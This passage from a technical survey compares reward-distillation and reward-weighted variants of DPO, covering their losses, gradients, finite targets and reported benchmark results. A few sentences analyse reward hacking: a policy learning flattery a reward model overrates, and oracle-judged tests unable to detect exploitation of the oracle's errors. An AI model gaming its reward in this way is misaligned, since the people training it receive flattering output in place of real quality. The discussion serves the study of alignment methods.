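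The other version, *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), trains online. In each round, the current policy writes one response to a prompt, and a second response comes from the same policy or from a fixed dataset. The reward model scores both, and the policy trains on the squared loss. The reference in that loss is the policy from the start of the round, so it changes each round. If the fit is exact, a round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and normalizes. After T such rounds the factor is exp(T · r/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/T. The total drift in REBEL therefore grows with the number of rounds, whereas in d-DPO the reference stays fixed and longer training doesn't move the target.

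Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda, in *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, later derived REBEL in a different way and ran it offline. When the dataset and reference are fixed, REBEL's loss is the same as d-DPO's.

### Comparing probabilities instead of margins

NVIDIA introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) in 2024, when it trained its Nemotron-4 340B model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, then generalized the method. The original loss converts both margins into Bradley-Terry probabilities before comparing them. The reward margin, multiplied by a scale factor η, gives y₁ a probability q = σ(ηm) of winning. The implicit margin gives it a probability p = σ(z). The loss is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, that is, between two biased coins with these probabilities:

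L = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Expanding the logarithms separates out the terms q log q and (1 − q) log(1 − q), which don't depend on the policy. The part that the optimizer can change is

−q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z)

The first term is the DPO loss with y₁ labeled the winner, weighted by q. The second is the DPO loss with the opposite label, weighted by 1 − q. The soft label q therefore has the same effect as labels from a large group of annotators, a fraction q of whom chose y₁, so the margin that minimizes the loss is finite.

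The derivative with respect to z is −q(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − q)σ(z), which simplifies to σ(z) − q. It is zero when z = ηm.

When a pair has an explicit margin of 2 and η is 1, q is 0.881. If training has brought the pair's implicit margin to 4, p is 0.982. The derivative of the DPO loss is then 0.982 − 1 = −0.018, so the next step widens the implicit margin further. The derivative of the KL loss is 0.982 − 0.881 = 0.101, so the next step narrows it. The squared loss ½(z − 2)² also narrows it, with a derivative of 2, about twenty times that of the KL loss.

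An overall factor of twenty matters little, because common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel the scale of the gradients. But the two losses also distribute their effort differently across pairs. Close to the target, the KL loss is approximately

½ · q(1 − q) · (z − ηm)²

This is a squared loss weighted by how uncertain the comparison is. The weight is 0.25 for an even match, 0.105 for a margin of 2 and 0.0025 for a margin of 6. If a policy overshoots from 6 to 10, the squared loss pulls it back with a gradient of 4, and the KL loss with a gradient of 0.002.

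Margins of 6 and 10 correspond to winning probabilities of 99.75% and 99.995%, which are hard to distinguish with a preference dataset. The exact size of a large margin therefore depends mostly on how the reward model happened to train. The squared loss still trains the policy to match it, and a few extreme scores can dominate a batch. Such differences barely affect the KL loss, but for the same reason it does little to restrain a policy that has overshot a large target. On pairs with large target margins, the KL loss behaves almost like DPO, even though preventing runaway margins was one of the main reasons for adding a reward model.

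### A common form for the losses

The general form of RPO that Sun and colleagues propose is

L = D[z ‖ ηm]

where D is any measure of distance between the implicit margin and its target. Several existing methods are special cases of it. If m is infinite, q is 1, the second term of the KL loss vanishes, and −log σ(z) remains, which is the DPO loss. In this sense DPO distils a reward model that is infinitely sure of every label.

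| Method | Distance | Target for the margin of the labelled winner |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bernoulli KL | Infinite |
| Label-smoothed DPO | Bernoulli KL | The same finite number for every pair |
| IPO | Squared | The same finite number for every pair |
| d-DPO | Squared | The reward model's margin |
| RPO as first used | Bernoulli KL | The reward model's margin times η |

Label-smoothed DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Zhang and colleagues set this share to 30% in their baseline, which gives every pair a target probability of 0.7 and a target margin of 0.85. For IPO, Sun and colleagues give a target margin of ½, and Fisch and colleagues give 1. The loss is the same in both cases, but their values of β differ by a factor of two.

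IPO gives every preference pair the same target margin, so labels that agree on a ranking can still produce conflicting targets. Suppose the data ranks a third response above a second and the second above a first. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts the third response two target margins above the first. Adding a label that directly prefers the third to the first should increase our confidence in the ranking, since it agrees with the other two. But IPO sets the target for this pair to one margin as well, and no set of scores can meet all three targets. Fisch and colleagues show that the best compromise shrinks the gap between the first and third responses from 2 target margins to 4/3. Targets from a reward model avoid this conflict because each is a difference between two scores, so they always add up.

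The general form also covers more than two responses per prompt. For K responses, Sun and colleagues turn the explicit rewards into a probability distribution by taking exp(ηr) for each response and dividing by the sum. They do the same with the implicit rewards, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The partition function multiplies every term by the same factor, so it cancels in the division. For the squared version, they subtract the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward, which also removes the partition function.

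If the K responses are sampled from the current policy at every step, the squared version has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an established reinforcement learning algorithm. This considerably narrows the difference between reward distillation and RLHF. d-DPO is a supervised method mainly because its responses are fixed in advance.

### Keeping the label in the loss

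Under d-DPO and RPO, the original labels affect the policy only through the reward model. If the reward model misjudges a pair that the annotator got right, the policy learns the misjudgment. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), the method of Zhang and colleagues, reduces this risk by mixing the DPO loss with the distillation loss. With y₁ as the labelled winner and q = σ(m), the loss for one pair is

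L = −α log σ(z) + (1 − α) · [−q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z)]

where α lies between 0 and 1. Collecting the terms gives log σ(z) a weight of α + (1 − α)q and log σ(−z) a weight of (1 − α)(1 − q). The weights sum to one, so DP3O is the KL loss with a different target probability:

q_α = α + (1 − α)q

Setting α to 1 gives DPO, and setting it to 0 gives RPO's KL loss with η = 1. The derivative is σ(z) − q_α. In the example with an explicit margin of 2, α = 0.5 raises the target probability from 0.881 to 0.940 and the target margin from 2 to about 2.76.

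The label matters most when the reward model ranks the two responses in the opposite order. Suppose the explicit margin is −1, so the reward model assigns only a 26.9% probability to the labelled winner being preferred. Pure distillation trains the policy towards a margin of −1, which reverses the annotator's order. With α = 0.5, DP3O has a target probability of 0.634 and a target margin of 0.55, which still slightly favours the labelled winner.

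The table gives the targets for both cases. It also gives the negative of the derivative with respect to z, which is the direction and strength of the next update. A positive number means the update widens the labelled winner's lead.

| Loss | Target, m = 2 | Update at z = 4 | Target, m = −1 | Update at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | +0.018 | Infinite | +0.5 |
| Bernoulli KL | 2 | −0.101 | −1 | −0.231 |
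| Half the squared error | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| DP3O, α = 0.5 | 2.76 | −0.042 | 0.55 | +0.134 |

q_α stays above α however low the reward model scores the labelled winner. At α = 0.5 or more, the labelled winner therefore always ranks first, and the reward model can only shrink its lead. For the reward model to be able to reverse wrong labels, α must be below 0.5. At α = 0.2, for example, the order reverses when the explicit margin falls below about −0.51. The right setting depends on whether the labels or the reward model's scores contain more errors, which can vary from pair to pair. Zhang and colleagues use a single α for the whole dataset but suggest a separate value for each pair as future work.

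Mixing in the label also makes the targets inconsistent across pairs, whereas reward margins alone are consistent. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the labels agree with that order, DP3O at α = 0.5 sets a target of 1.86 for each neighbouring pair. These add up to a gap of 3.72 between the first and last responses, but the target for that pair is 2.76. The policy can't match all three targets exactly, so it can only approximate them, as under IPO.

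### What soft labels gain and cost

A single hard label is a noisy measurement of a preference probability. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ 75% of the time and the policy's implicit probability is also 0.75. The DPO loss on this pair is 0.29 if the annotator chooses y₁ and 1.39 if the annotator chooses y₂. With the true probability as a soft label, the loss is 0.56 either way. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the average loss over a dataset varies no more with true soft labels than with hard ones.

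Nobody has the true probabilities, so DP3O uses the reward model's estimates, which introduce errors of their own. Zhang and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound (Theorem 4.4). With probability at least 1 − δ over n training pairs,

R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + O(√(V · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + log|Π|/n) + O((1 − α) · E‖p̂ − p*‖)

R(π) is the expected cross-entropy between the true preference probabilities and the policy's implicit ones, and R̂(π) is the DP3O loss on the training data. V is the variance of that loss across pairs, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The last term measures how far the reward model's probabilities p̂ are from the true ones, p*.

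At α = 1 the last term disappears, but V includes all the noise in the labels. Lowering α reduces the noise and increases the weight on the reward model's errors. In the 75% example, α = 0.5 halves the standard deviation of the loss, from 0.48 at α = 1 to 0.24, and gives the reward model's error half the weight it has at α = 0. The bound doesn't show that DP3O beats DPO, because that depends on the accuracy of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as dependent on the problem.

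The analysis also treats the reward model as fixed, even though that model was trained on the same pairs it scores. A reward model that has memorized its training labels will return probabilities near 0 or 1 for those pairs, so its soft labels will be about as noisy as the hard ones. Developers could split the data in two, train a reward model on each half, and have each model score the half it wasn't trained on, though each would learn from fewer pairs.

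The proof also requires the policy's implicit probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1, which DPO doesn't ensure. R(π) measures how well the policy predicts preferences between given responses, not whether it can write good ones, and the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed that the two can differ.

### Setting β and the reward scale

Both distillation losses are minimized when the log-odds between the two responses have shifted from their reference value by ηm/β, so doubling η has the same effect on the target as halving β. For the squared loss, the two changes give the same loss up to a constant factor, so Sun and colleagues fix η at 1 and tune only β.

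In the KL loss, η also determines how certain the target probabilities are. With m = 2, η = 1 and β = 0.1, the target shift in the log-odds is 20 and the target probability is 0.881. With η = 10 and β = 1, the target shift is still 20, but the target probability differs from 1 by two parts in a billion. If the policy overshoots to a shift of 30, the first setting pulls z back by 0.07 and the second by almost nothing.

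When η is very large, the KL loss becomes the DPO loss with the reward model's choices as hard labels. A very small η makes every target probability close to one half, where the KL loss is roughly one eighth of the squared error. Sun and colleagues searched η from 1 to 100 and β from 0.001 to 0.01. A value of η that works well for one reward model may not suit another whose scores have a different scale.

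When β is this small, the policy has to move far from the reference model to reach its targets. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.01 for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. At that value, an explicit margin of 2 requires the log-odds between two responses to shift by 200. If both responses are 200 tokens long and share the shift equally, each token of the winner has to become about 1.65 times as likely on average, and each token of the loser less likely by the same factor.

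Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained for one pass over the data, which may stop well before that. If so, the finite target never takes effect, and distillation differs from DPO only in how much weight it gives each pair. The weights already differ substantially at the first step, where z is 0. DPO pushes every pair apart with a strength of 0.5, while the KL loss uses q − 0.5, which is 0.38 for an explicit margin of 2 and 0.05 for a margin of 0.2. A policy can therefore benefit from learning less from pairs with small explicit margins, even if it never comes near its targets. Developers can find out which mechanism is at work by comparing the implicit margins at the end of training with the stored ones.

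### When distillation is equivalent to RLHF

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues shows that, under three conditions, any policy that minimizes the squared distillation loss among all possible policies also maximizes the RLHF objective for the same reward and β. The reference policy must give every possible response a nonzero probability. The distribution of training pairs must give a nonzero probability to every prompt with every pair of responses. The reward must be deterministic and finite.

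The optimal RLHF policy satisfies m = z for every pair, so its distillation loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Any other minimizer must also have zero loss on every pair, so it gives any two responses the same probability ratio as the optimal policy does. Since the probabilities sum to one, these ratios determine them, and the two policies are identical.

The same argument works for RPO's KL loss, with ηr as the reward, because that loss is also zero only when the margins match. It doesn't work for DP3O with α above zero, because its targets are generally not differences between the scores of any single reward function.

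The theorem holds for any finite reward, including a bad one. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, distillation under these conditions produces the same flattering policy as RLHF would, so being equivalent to RLHF does not protect against reward hacking.

No real dataset meets the condition on the training pairs. Pythia has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, while a preference dataset might contain 10⁵ pairs. The condition is somewhat stronger than necessary for the proof. A chain of pairs that links every response to every other would fix all the ratios, so N − 1 pairs are enough for N responses, but every response still has to appear in some pair. When the pairs share no responses, as in most preference datasets, zero loss fixes only the ratio within each pair, as in the earlier three-response example.

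*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a related result by Song and colleagues: offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the optimal policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it generates its own responses. If μ(y|x) is the probability that the data collection produces response y to prompt x, the data has global coverage with constant C when the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), over responses drawn from π, is at most C for every policy π. Partial coverage requires this only for the optimal policy.

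Global coverage in this sense is nearly as demanding as the condition in Theorem 1. It must hold even for the policy that always gives the response least likely to appear in the data. For that policy the average is 1/μ, so C must be at least the number of possible responses. The result concerns DPO and IPO, but its reasoning also applies to d-DPO, which is IPO with a different target. A response missing from the data contributes nothing to the loss, even if the reward model could have scored it accurately.

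Actual training depends less on coverage than this worst case suggests. The policy starts at the reference, and because its parameters are shared across responses, what it learns about one carries over to similar ones. The training data therefore needs to cover mainly the responses that the policy is likely to give before and after training.

The difficulty depends on β. For example, the reference might produce a response once in a million samples, with a reward 2 points above that of all the others. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by about 7, so it remains very rare, and pairs sampled from the reference cover nearly all the responses the optimal policy is likely to give. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, and the optimal policy gives this response more than 99% of the time, but a dataset with a few samples per prompt will almost certainly not contain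 it. The theorem's assumption therefore fails most seriously at the small values of β that many experiments use.

Sampling and scoring more responses per prompt helps. Mao and colleagues sample from the fine-tuned model, which is also the reference, so their data covers common responses well but still misses rare ones. REBEL samples from the current policy in each round, so if the policy drifts towards unusual text, REBEL scores that text in the next round and can correct the drift. This means giving up the fixed dataset, but developers who want to keep it can instead add a forward KL term, which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the reference.

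## Using reward scores as margins, weights or pair labels

Distillation replaces DPO's loss with one that has a different minimum. Developers can also keep the DPO loss, −log σ(z), and use the reward scores only to adjust it. They can subtract a number from the implicit margin z, multiply each pair's loss by a weight, or use the scores to choose which response counts as the winner.

These changes take little extra code, but most of them still push the margin towards infinity, as DPO does. The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the margin z is −σ(−z), which is negative at every finite z, so each update increases the margin. A method gives the policy a finite target only if the derivative of its loss changes sign at some margin.

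### Offsets from score gaps

DPO treats a narrow preference in the same way as a strong one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed requiring a larger implicit margin where the winner's score is much higher than the loser's. Their method, ODPO, minimizes

L = −log σ(z − Δ), where Δ = α · f(s⁺ − s⁻)

The scores s⁺ and s⁻ can come from a reward model, a classifier or human raters. The function f is increasing, α sets the strength of the offset, and Δ = 0 gives DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(z) is the probability that the winner's reward is higher after adding Gumbel noise to each reward. ODPO instead maximizes the probability that the winner's noisy reward is higher by at least Δ.

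The derivative of this loss is −σ(Δ − z), which is also negative everywhere. With an offset of 2, a policy whose margin has just reached 2 still gets an update of strength 0.5, the same as DPO's first update. At a margin of 4 the strength is 0.119, compared with 0.018 for DPO. The offset therefore makes the updates fade later, but the loss still approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity.

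Subtracting Δ has the same effect as multiplying the reference odds of the winner over the loser by e^(Δ/β). On a dataset where no response appears twice, ODPO is therefore DPO with a different reference policy, and the proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's minimum lies at infinity also applies to it, provided the reference gives every response some probability. At β = 0.1, an offset of 2 means the policy's log-odds must move 20 further to reach the same loss. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for margin-based losses in general, where the margin affects the size of an update.

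In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α to 1 and f to the logarithm. If g is the score gap, the loss becomes

L = log(1 + g · e^(−z))

and the first update has strength g/(1 + g). A gap of 1 gives 0.5, as in DPO, while a gap of 0.01 gives about 0.01. With gaps below 1 the offset is negative, so ODPO asks for less than DPO does. This happened often in their sentiment experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The classifier's scores ran from 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore always had a negative offset, and even the clearest contrast had an offset of only 0.69.

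The first experiment compared ODPO with DPO at 14 settings of β each, sampling twice from each model. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, ODPO produced all of the results with the best trade-off between sentiment and KL divergence, and with 7,500 it produced 66% of them. In a second experiment, on toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs the two methods were close.

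The advantage was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the offset came from human ratings on a seven-point scale. ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

Replacing the logarithm with the raw score gap, which is never negative, worsened the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Models with the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, while models with the raw gap needed a divergence of about 1. Part of ODPO's benefit may therefore come from learning less from near-ties rather than from requiring larger margins for clear wins.

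An overestimated reward gap makes training push the two responses too far apart, while an underestimated one leaves the pair with almost no effect on the policy. But an offset can't reverse a label. If a separate reward model scored the labelled winner 1 point lower than the loser, and developers used −1 as the offset, the first update would still favour the labelled winner, with a strength of 0.27. In the sentiment and toxicity experiments, the scores also determined the labels, so a wrong ranking would have put a wrong label in the training data.

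### Offsets from a teacher model

A larger language model can supply the offset in place of a reward model. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, train a small student this way, using a larger teacher that has already gone through DPO. Their method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), computes a value for each partial text s from the teacher's logits Q(s, a), the raw scores for each possible next token a:

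V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The value is high when the teacher sees many promising continuations. Each token then earns a shaping reward equal to the change in V that it causes. Over a whole response, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value at the end minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both responses, so it cancels too. In the version of the method with a reference policy, the loss is therefore

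L = −log σ(z − α(V(x, y⁺) − V(x, y⁻)))

This is ODPO's loss with the teacher's value gap as the offset, so it has no finite target either.

Kwon and colleagues cite a classic result in reinforcement learning to argue that the shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof relies on the total shaping reward depending only on the start and end states. But in text generation the end state is the entire response, so the total can differ between any two responses and change which one is better. The guarantee would hold if every finished response had a value of zero, but then the two totals would cancel and leave plain DPO. The teacher can therefore influence the student only through a term that the guarantee doesn't cover.

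The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and a 1-billion-parameter one as the student. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4o mini grading the answers, the TVKD student scored 3.97 after training on one dataset and 3.98 on another, compared with 3.70 and 3.77 for DPO. Matching the teacher's whole implicit margin, as in d-DPO, gave 3.61 and 3.58. The best α was 0.7, with worse performance at both higher and lower values.

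The quality of the teacher's signal is less clear. Its shaping reward gave the preferred response the higher score in only 25.8% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for log-probabilities. Guessing would give 50%, so either the measure is stricter than the paper's description or the teacher usually favoured the rejected response. Adding a constant to every logit at one position changes V but not the teacher's token probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't determine V, which is another reason to expect noise in the signal.

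When the teacher had received only supervised fine-tuning, the student scored 3.73 on the second dataset, slightly below plain DPO. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a badly estimated value can interfere with learning.

### Weights from the reward margin

Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO) uses the explicit margin m to decide how much each pair counts. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, starts from earlier findings that pairs with a wide margin benefit from cautious training and pairs with a narrow margin from more aggressive training. The loss is

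L = −w(m) · log σ(z)

where w(m) = σ(c · m)/σ(m) if m > −τ, and w(m) = 1 otherwise. The coefficient c falls smoothly from c_max to c_min as the size of the margin grows, and equals 1 at the threshold τ. A setting λ controls how sharply it falls.

Rho's stability test used c_max = 4 and τ = 7. Adding c_min = 0 and λ = 1 for illustration gives these weights:

| Explicit margin of the labelled winner | Weight |
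|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 0.0002 |
| −8 | 1 |

When the reward model agrees with the label, MADPO's weights vary only by about a factor of two. They have a much larger effect when it moderately disagrees, almost removing those pairs from training. When it strongly disagrees, the weight returns to 1 because of a cap, without which the formula would give these pairs enormous weights.

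A positive weight can't change the sign of the loss's derivative, −w(m) · σ(−z), so the loss on a pair with a single label still has its minimum at infinity. Rho states in Proposition 4.1 that the optimal implicit margin is finite and equal to c · m. But the proof averages over both possible labels, as if annotators had compared the same two responses many times and chosen each in proportion to its Bradley-Terry probability. Plain DPO would also have a finite optimum on such data, at m. For an explicit margin of 2, MADPO raises that optimum from 2 to about 7.8.

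The proof also covers only pairs below the threshold. For wider margins, the loss in the appendix has its optimum at log σ(c · m) − log σ(−m), which is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below m. In the example above, a margin of 10 gives an optimum of 9.6, whereas c · m would be 0.65. MADPO therefore slows learning on easy pairs but hardly lowers their target, even with ideal data.

Rho tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 98,000 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, comparing each pair of summaries in both orders. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, 2 to 11 points against β-DPO (which adapts β for each batch) and 65 to 68 points against IPO. IPO was the only method compared that has a finite target for every pair, so a finite target doesn't help if it is wrong.

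An ablation measured the net win rates of partial versions against the untrained base model. Adjusting only the pairs below the threshold gave 80% to 83%, and adjusting only those above it gave 48% to 52%. DPO scored 42% to 45%. Rho attributes the gain from adjusting pairs below the threshold to stronger learning from subtle preferences. But that version also ignores labels that the reward model moderately contradicts, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects.

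The same ambiguity might explain why ODPO and MADPO can both improve on DPO, even though ODPO with a logarithmic offset learns less from near-ties and MADPO learns slightly more. A near-tie could reflect a small but real difference in quality or an essentially random label, so learning from near-ties is less risky for a method that removes contradicted labels.

If the reward model is wrong and the label is right, MADPO may discard a good pair. If the label is wrong and the reward model is very sure of it, the policy still learns the label at full strength. In the stability test, Rho reversed the labels of pairs with large margins until the reversed pairs made up 30% of the data. MADPO's gradients stayed about as small as DPO's, while the uncapped version's grew by orders of magnitude. This shows that MADPO's training stays stable, but not that it keeps the policy from learning the false labels.

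*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the policy's own margin to measure how well the policy agrees with each label, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. The drawback is that the policy is used to assess the same data it is trained on.

### A reward head inside the policy

Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO) departs further from DPO. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, first train a reward model, which they call the oracle, and then give the policy a second output head that predicts rewards r̂. The policy learns to predict the oracle's margins and to follow the preference labels at the same time, without a reference policy:

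L = (m − (r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)))² − α(1 − p)^γ · log(π(y⁺|x)/(1 − π(y⁻|x)))

where p = σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)).

The first term looks like d-DPO's loss, but its target applies to the reward head instead of the policy's log-probabilities. The reward head doesn't generate text, so this term can change the policy's responses only through the layers that both heads share. In an ablation on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version with only this term by 90% to 10%. This is unsurprising, since the term doesn't directly train the policy to make good responses more likely.

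The second term trains the policy on the text itself. A whole response has such a small probability that 1 − π(y⁻|x) is practically 1, so the term effectively just raises the probability of the preferred response, with a weight of (1 − p)^γ. The weight shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one, but it reaches zero only in the limit, so the policy's margin has no finite target.

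Still, the term fades much faster than DPO's update. With γ = 2, once the winner is clearly ahead, each further tenfold rise in the odds cuts the weight about a hundredfold. At β = 0.1, the same rise cuts DPO's update by only about a fifth. The faster fading could limit drift in practice, but it doesn't prevent the winner from becoming very unlikely. In the earlier three-response example, the policy that produces the winner once in a thousand tries has p = 0.999, so the weight is one in a million and the term provides almost no correction.

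Without a reference policy, the weight also depends on length. If each token has a probability of 20%, a preferred response ten tokens longer than the rejected one starts out about 10 million times less likely and gets full weight, while one ten tokens shorter gets almost none. Dividing the log-probabilities by length would reduce this problem, but the published formula doesn't.

Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles with GPT-4o as judge. DRDO beat DPO in 81% of comparisons and e-DPO, an ensemble variant of d-DPO, in 78%. The methods differed much less when compared with human-written summaries, which won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against e-DPO and 58.5% against DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, DRDO won 62% of comparisons with DPO.

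The DRDO tests on UltraFeedback instructions used the oracle as the judge, and the larger models had average win rates of 72% to 76%. These results can't reveal reward hacking, because a policy that exploited the oracle's errors would also score well. The label still determines which response gains probability in DRDO, so oracle errors affect DRDO less directly than they affect d-DPO, but the oracle also can't directly correct a wrong label.

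### Labels for fresh samples

Iterative DPO uses the reward model to create new training pairs. *PILAF* (2025) credits the approach to two groups, Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues, who both published in 2024. One round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt. Lin and colleagues used eight.
2. The reward model scores all of them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes y⁺ and the lowest-scoring one becomes y⁻. If all the scores are equal, the prompt gives no pair.
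4. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

Developers can keep the reference policy fixed throughout, as in the *DriveDPO* (2025) formulation for self-driving cars, or replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared iterative DPO with REBEL. Replacing the reference lets the policy's total drift grow, as in REBEL.

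The scores determine which responses form a pair, but their size is then discarded. The best response gets the same label whether it outscores the worst by 0.1 or by 5. REBEL uses the same kind of fresh samples but keeps the score difference as its training target.

Labelling pairs with a reward model can strengthen DPO's tendency to push the implicit reward margin towards infinity. Human annotators sometimes disagree about the same pair, which gives DPO a finite optimum, but a frozen reward model always ranks two responses in the same order. Developers could restore a finite target by drawing each label at random, so that y₁ wins with probability σ(m). The average loss would then be RPO's soft-label loss, which is lowest when the implicit margin equals m.

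As with REBEL, fresh samples let the reward model correct a drift towards bad text, but only before the policy collapses. In the three-response example, the policy that has moved away from the winner produces the third response 99.9% of the time. If we drew eight samples per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts would get any other response. The rest would have no pair of different responses to correct the policy with.

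Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best and worst scores will differ by about 2.8 on average, and DPO will train on this difference as if it were real. *AIPO* (2024) describes this problem for self-generated responses, which are often too similar for a reward model to rank reliably, and suggests that it leads to long, uninformative answers. To counter this, it adds an offset that is larger where the reference policy agrees with the reward model's ranking.

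Errors that persist across rounds are more serious, because the policy can keep moving towards whatever the reward model overrates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that a judge can cause reward hacking if it doesn't improve along with the policy.

### Speed or a finite target

The table applies the methods to the two examples from the previous section. In the first, the reward model scores the labelled winner 2 points above the loser, and the policy has overshot to an implicit margin of 4. In the second, the reward model scores the labelled loser 1 point above the winner, and the policy has not yet moved. A positive number means that the method widens the labelled winner's lead. ODPO uses the raw score gap as its offset, and MADPO uses the settings above. The row for iterative DPO assumes that the reward model has relabelled the pair.

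| Method | Update at m = 2, z = 4 | Update at m = −1, z = 0 | Finite target for a pair with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.018 | +0.5 | No |
| ODPO | +0.119 | +0.269 | No |
| MADPO | +0.020 | +0.034 | No |
| Iterative DPO | +0.018 | −0.5 | No |
| Bernoulli KL | −0.101 | −0.231 | Yes |

Only the distillation loss corrects a policy that has overshot its target. TVKD behaves like ODPO with a different offset, and DRDO has a finite target only for its reward head. Among the methods that keep the DPO loss, only iterative DPO lets the reward model's scores reverse a label, and the reversed label gets full weight even when the scores are close.

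Controlling the speed can still help when training stops early, but a longer run or a higher learning rate can remove that protection.

Replacing −log σ(z − Δ) with (z − Δ)² turns the offset Δ into a target, because the derivative of the loss then changes sign at Δ. If Δ is the explicit margin, the result is d-DPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes a similar change to SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed offset and no reference policy, by minimizing the distance between the implicit margin and a chosen value.

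## Making the training target pessimistic

Distillation trains the policy towards one reward model's margins as if they were exact. But many reward functions fit the same comparisons and disagree about responses outside the dataset. This disagreement affects RLHF too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that aligning a policy to one reward model did not improve its score under another trained on the same data.

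The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy is learned from a fixed dataset, is pessimism. The learner considers every reward function that is plausible given the data and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable one. Some pessimistic methods use an ensemble of reward models. Others need no reward model, so comparing against them helps show whether adding one back is worthwhile.

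### The worst case over a set of rewards

Fisch and colleagues start from a set S of plausible rewards, for example several trained reward models, and look for the policy that maximizes

min over r in S of { E_π[r(x, y)] − E_π₀[r(x, y)] } − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The difference in braces is the policy's advantage, the amount by which its responses outscore those of the reference policy. The subtraction matters because preference comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. Without it, a reward model whose scores were all ten points below the others' would always be the worst case, regardless of the policy.

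The reference policy's advantage is zero under every reward, and its KL penalty is zero. The best policy must do at least as well, so it scores no lower than the reference under any reward in S. If one of those rewards is close to the true reward, the policy is very unlikely to be much worse than the reference.

This protection depends on what the set contains. If all the reward models in it overrate long answers, even the worst case favours length. If the set is too broad, training may not change the policy at all. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of one half each, and S contains one reward that scores them 1 and 0 and another that scores them 0 and 1. Any move away from the reference lowers the policy's score under one of the two rewards, so the best policy is the reference itself. Fisch and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable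 approximation of the true reward. This is sensible, but nobody can check whether a set contains such an approximation without knowing the true reward.

The paper's Theorem 2 simplifies the objective. For each reward r in S, let πᵣ be the optimal RLHF policy for that reward. The pessimistic solution is then the πᵣ with the lowest forward KL from the reference, KL(π₀ ‖ πᵣ). The forward KL averages log(π₀/π) over responses drawn from the reference, whereas the penalty in RLHF, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses.

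The proof swaps the order of the two steps. It first finds the best policy for each reward, then finds the reward whose best policy achieves the lowest value. From the DPO derivation, the best value of the RLHF objective for a reward r is β log Z. Subtracting the reference's average reward leaves β log Z − E_π₀[r]. Since r = β log(πᵣ/π₀) + β log Z, this equals β · KL(π₀ ‖ πᵣ). The worst reward is therefore the one that allows the least improvement over the reference, and its optimal policy is the closest to the reference.

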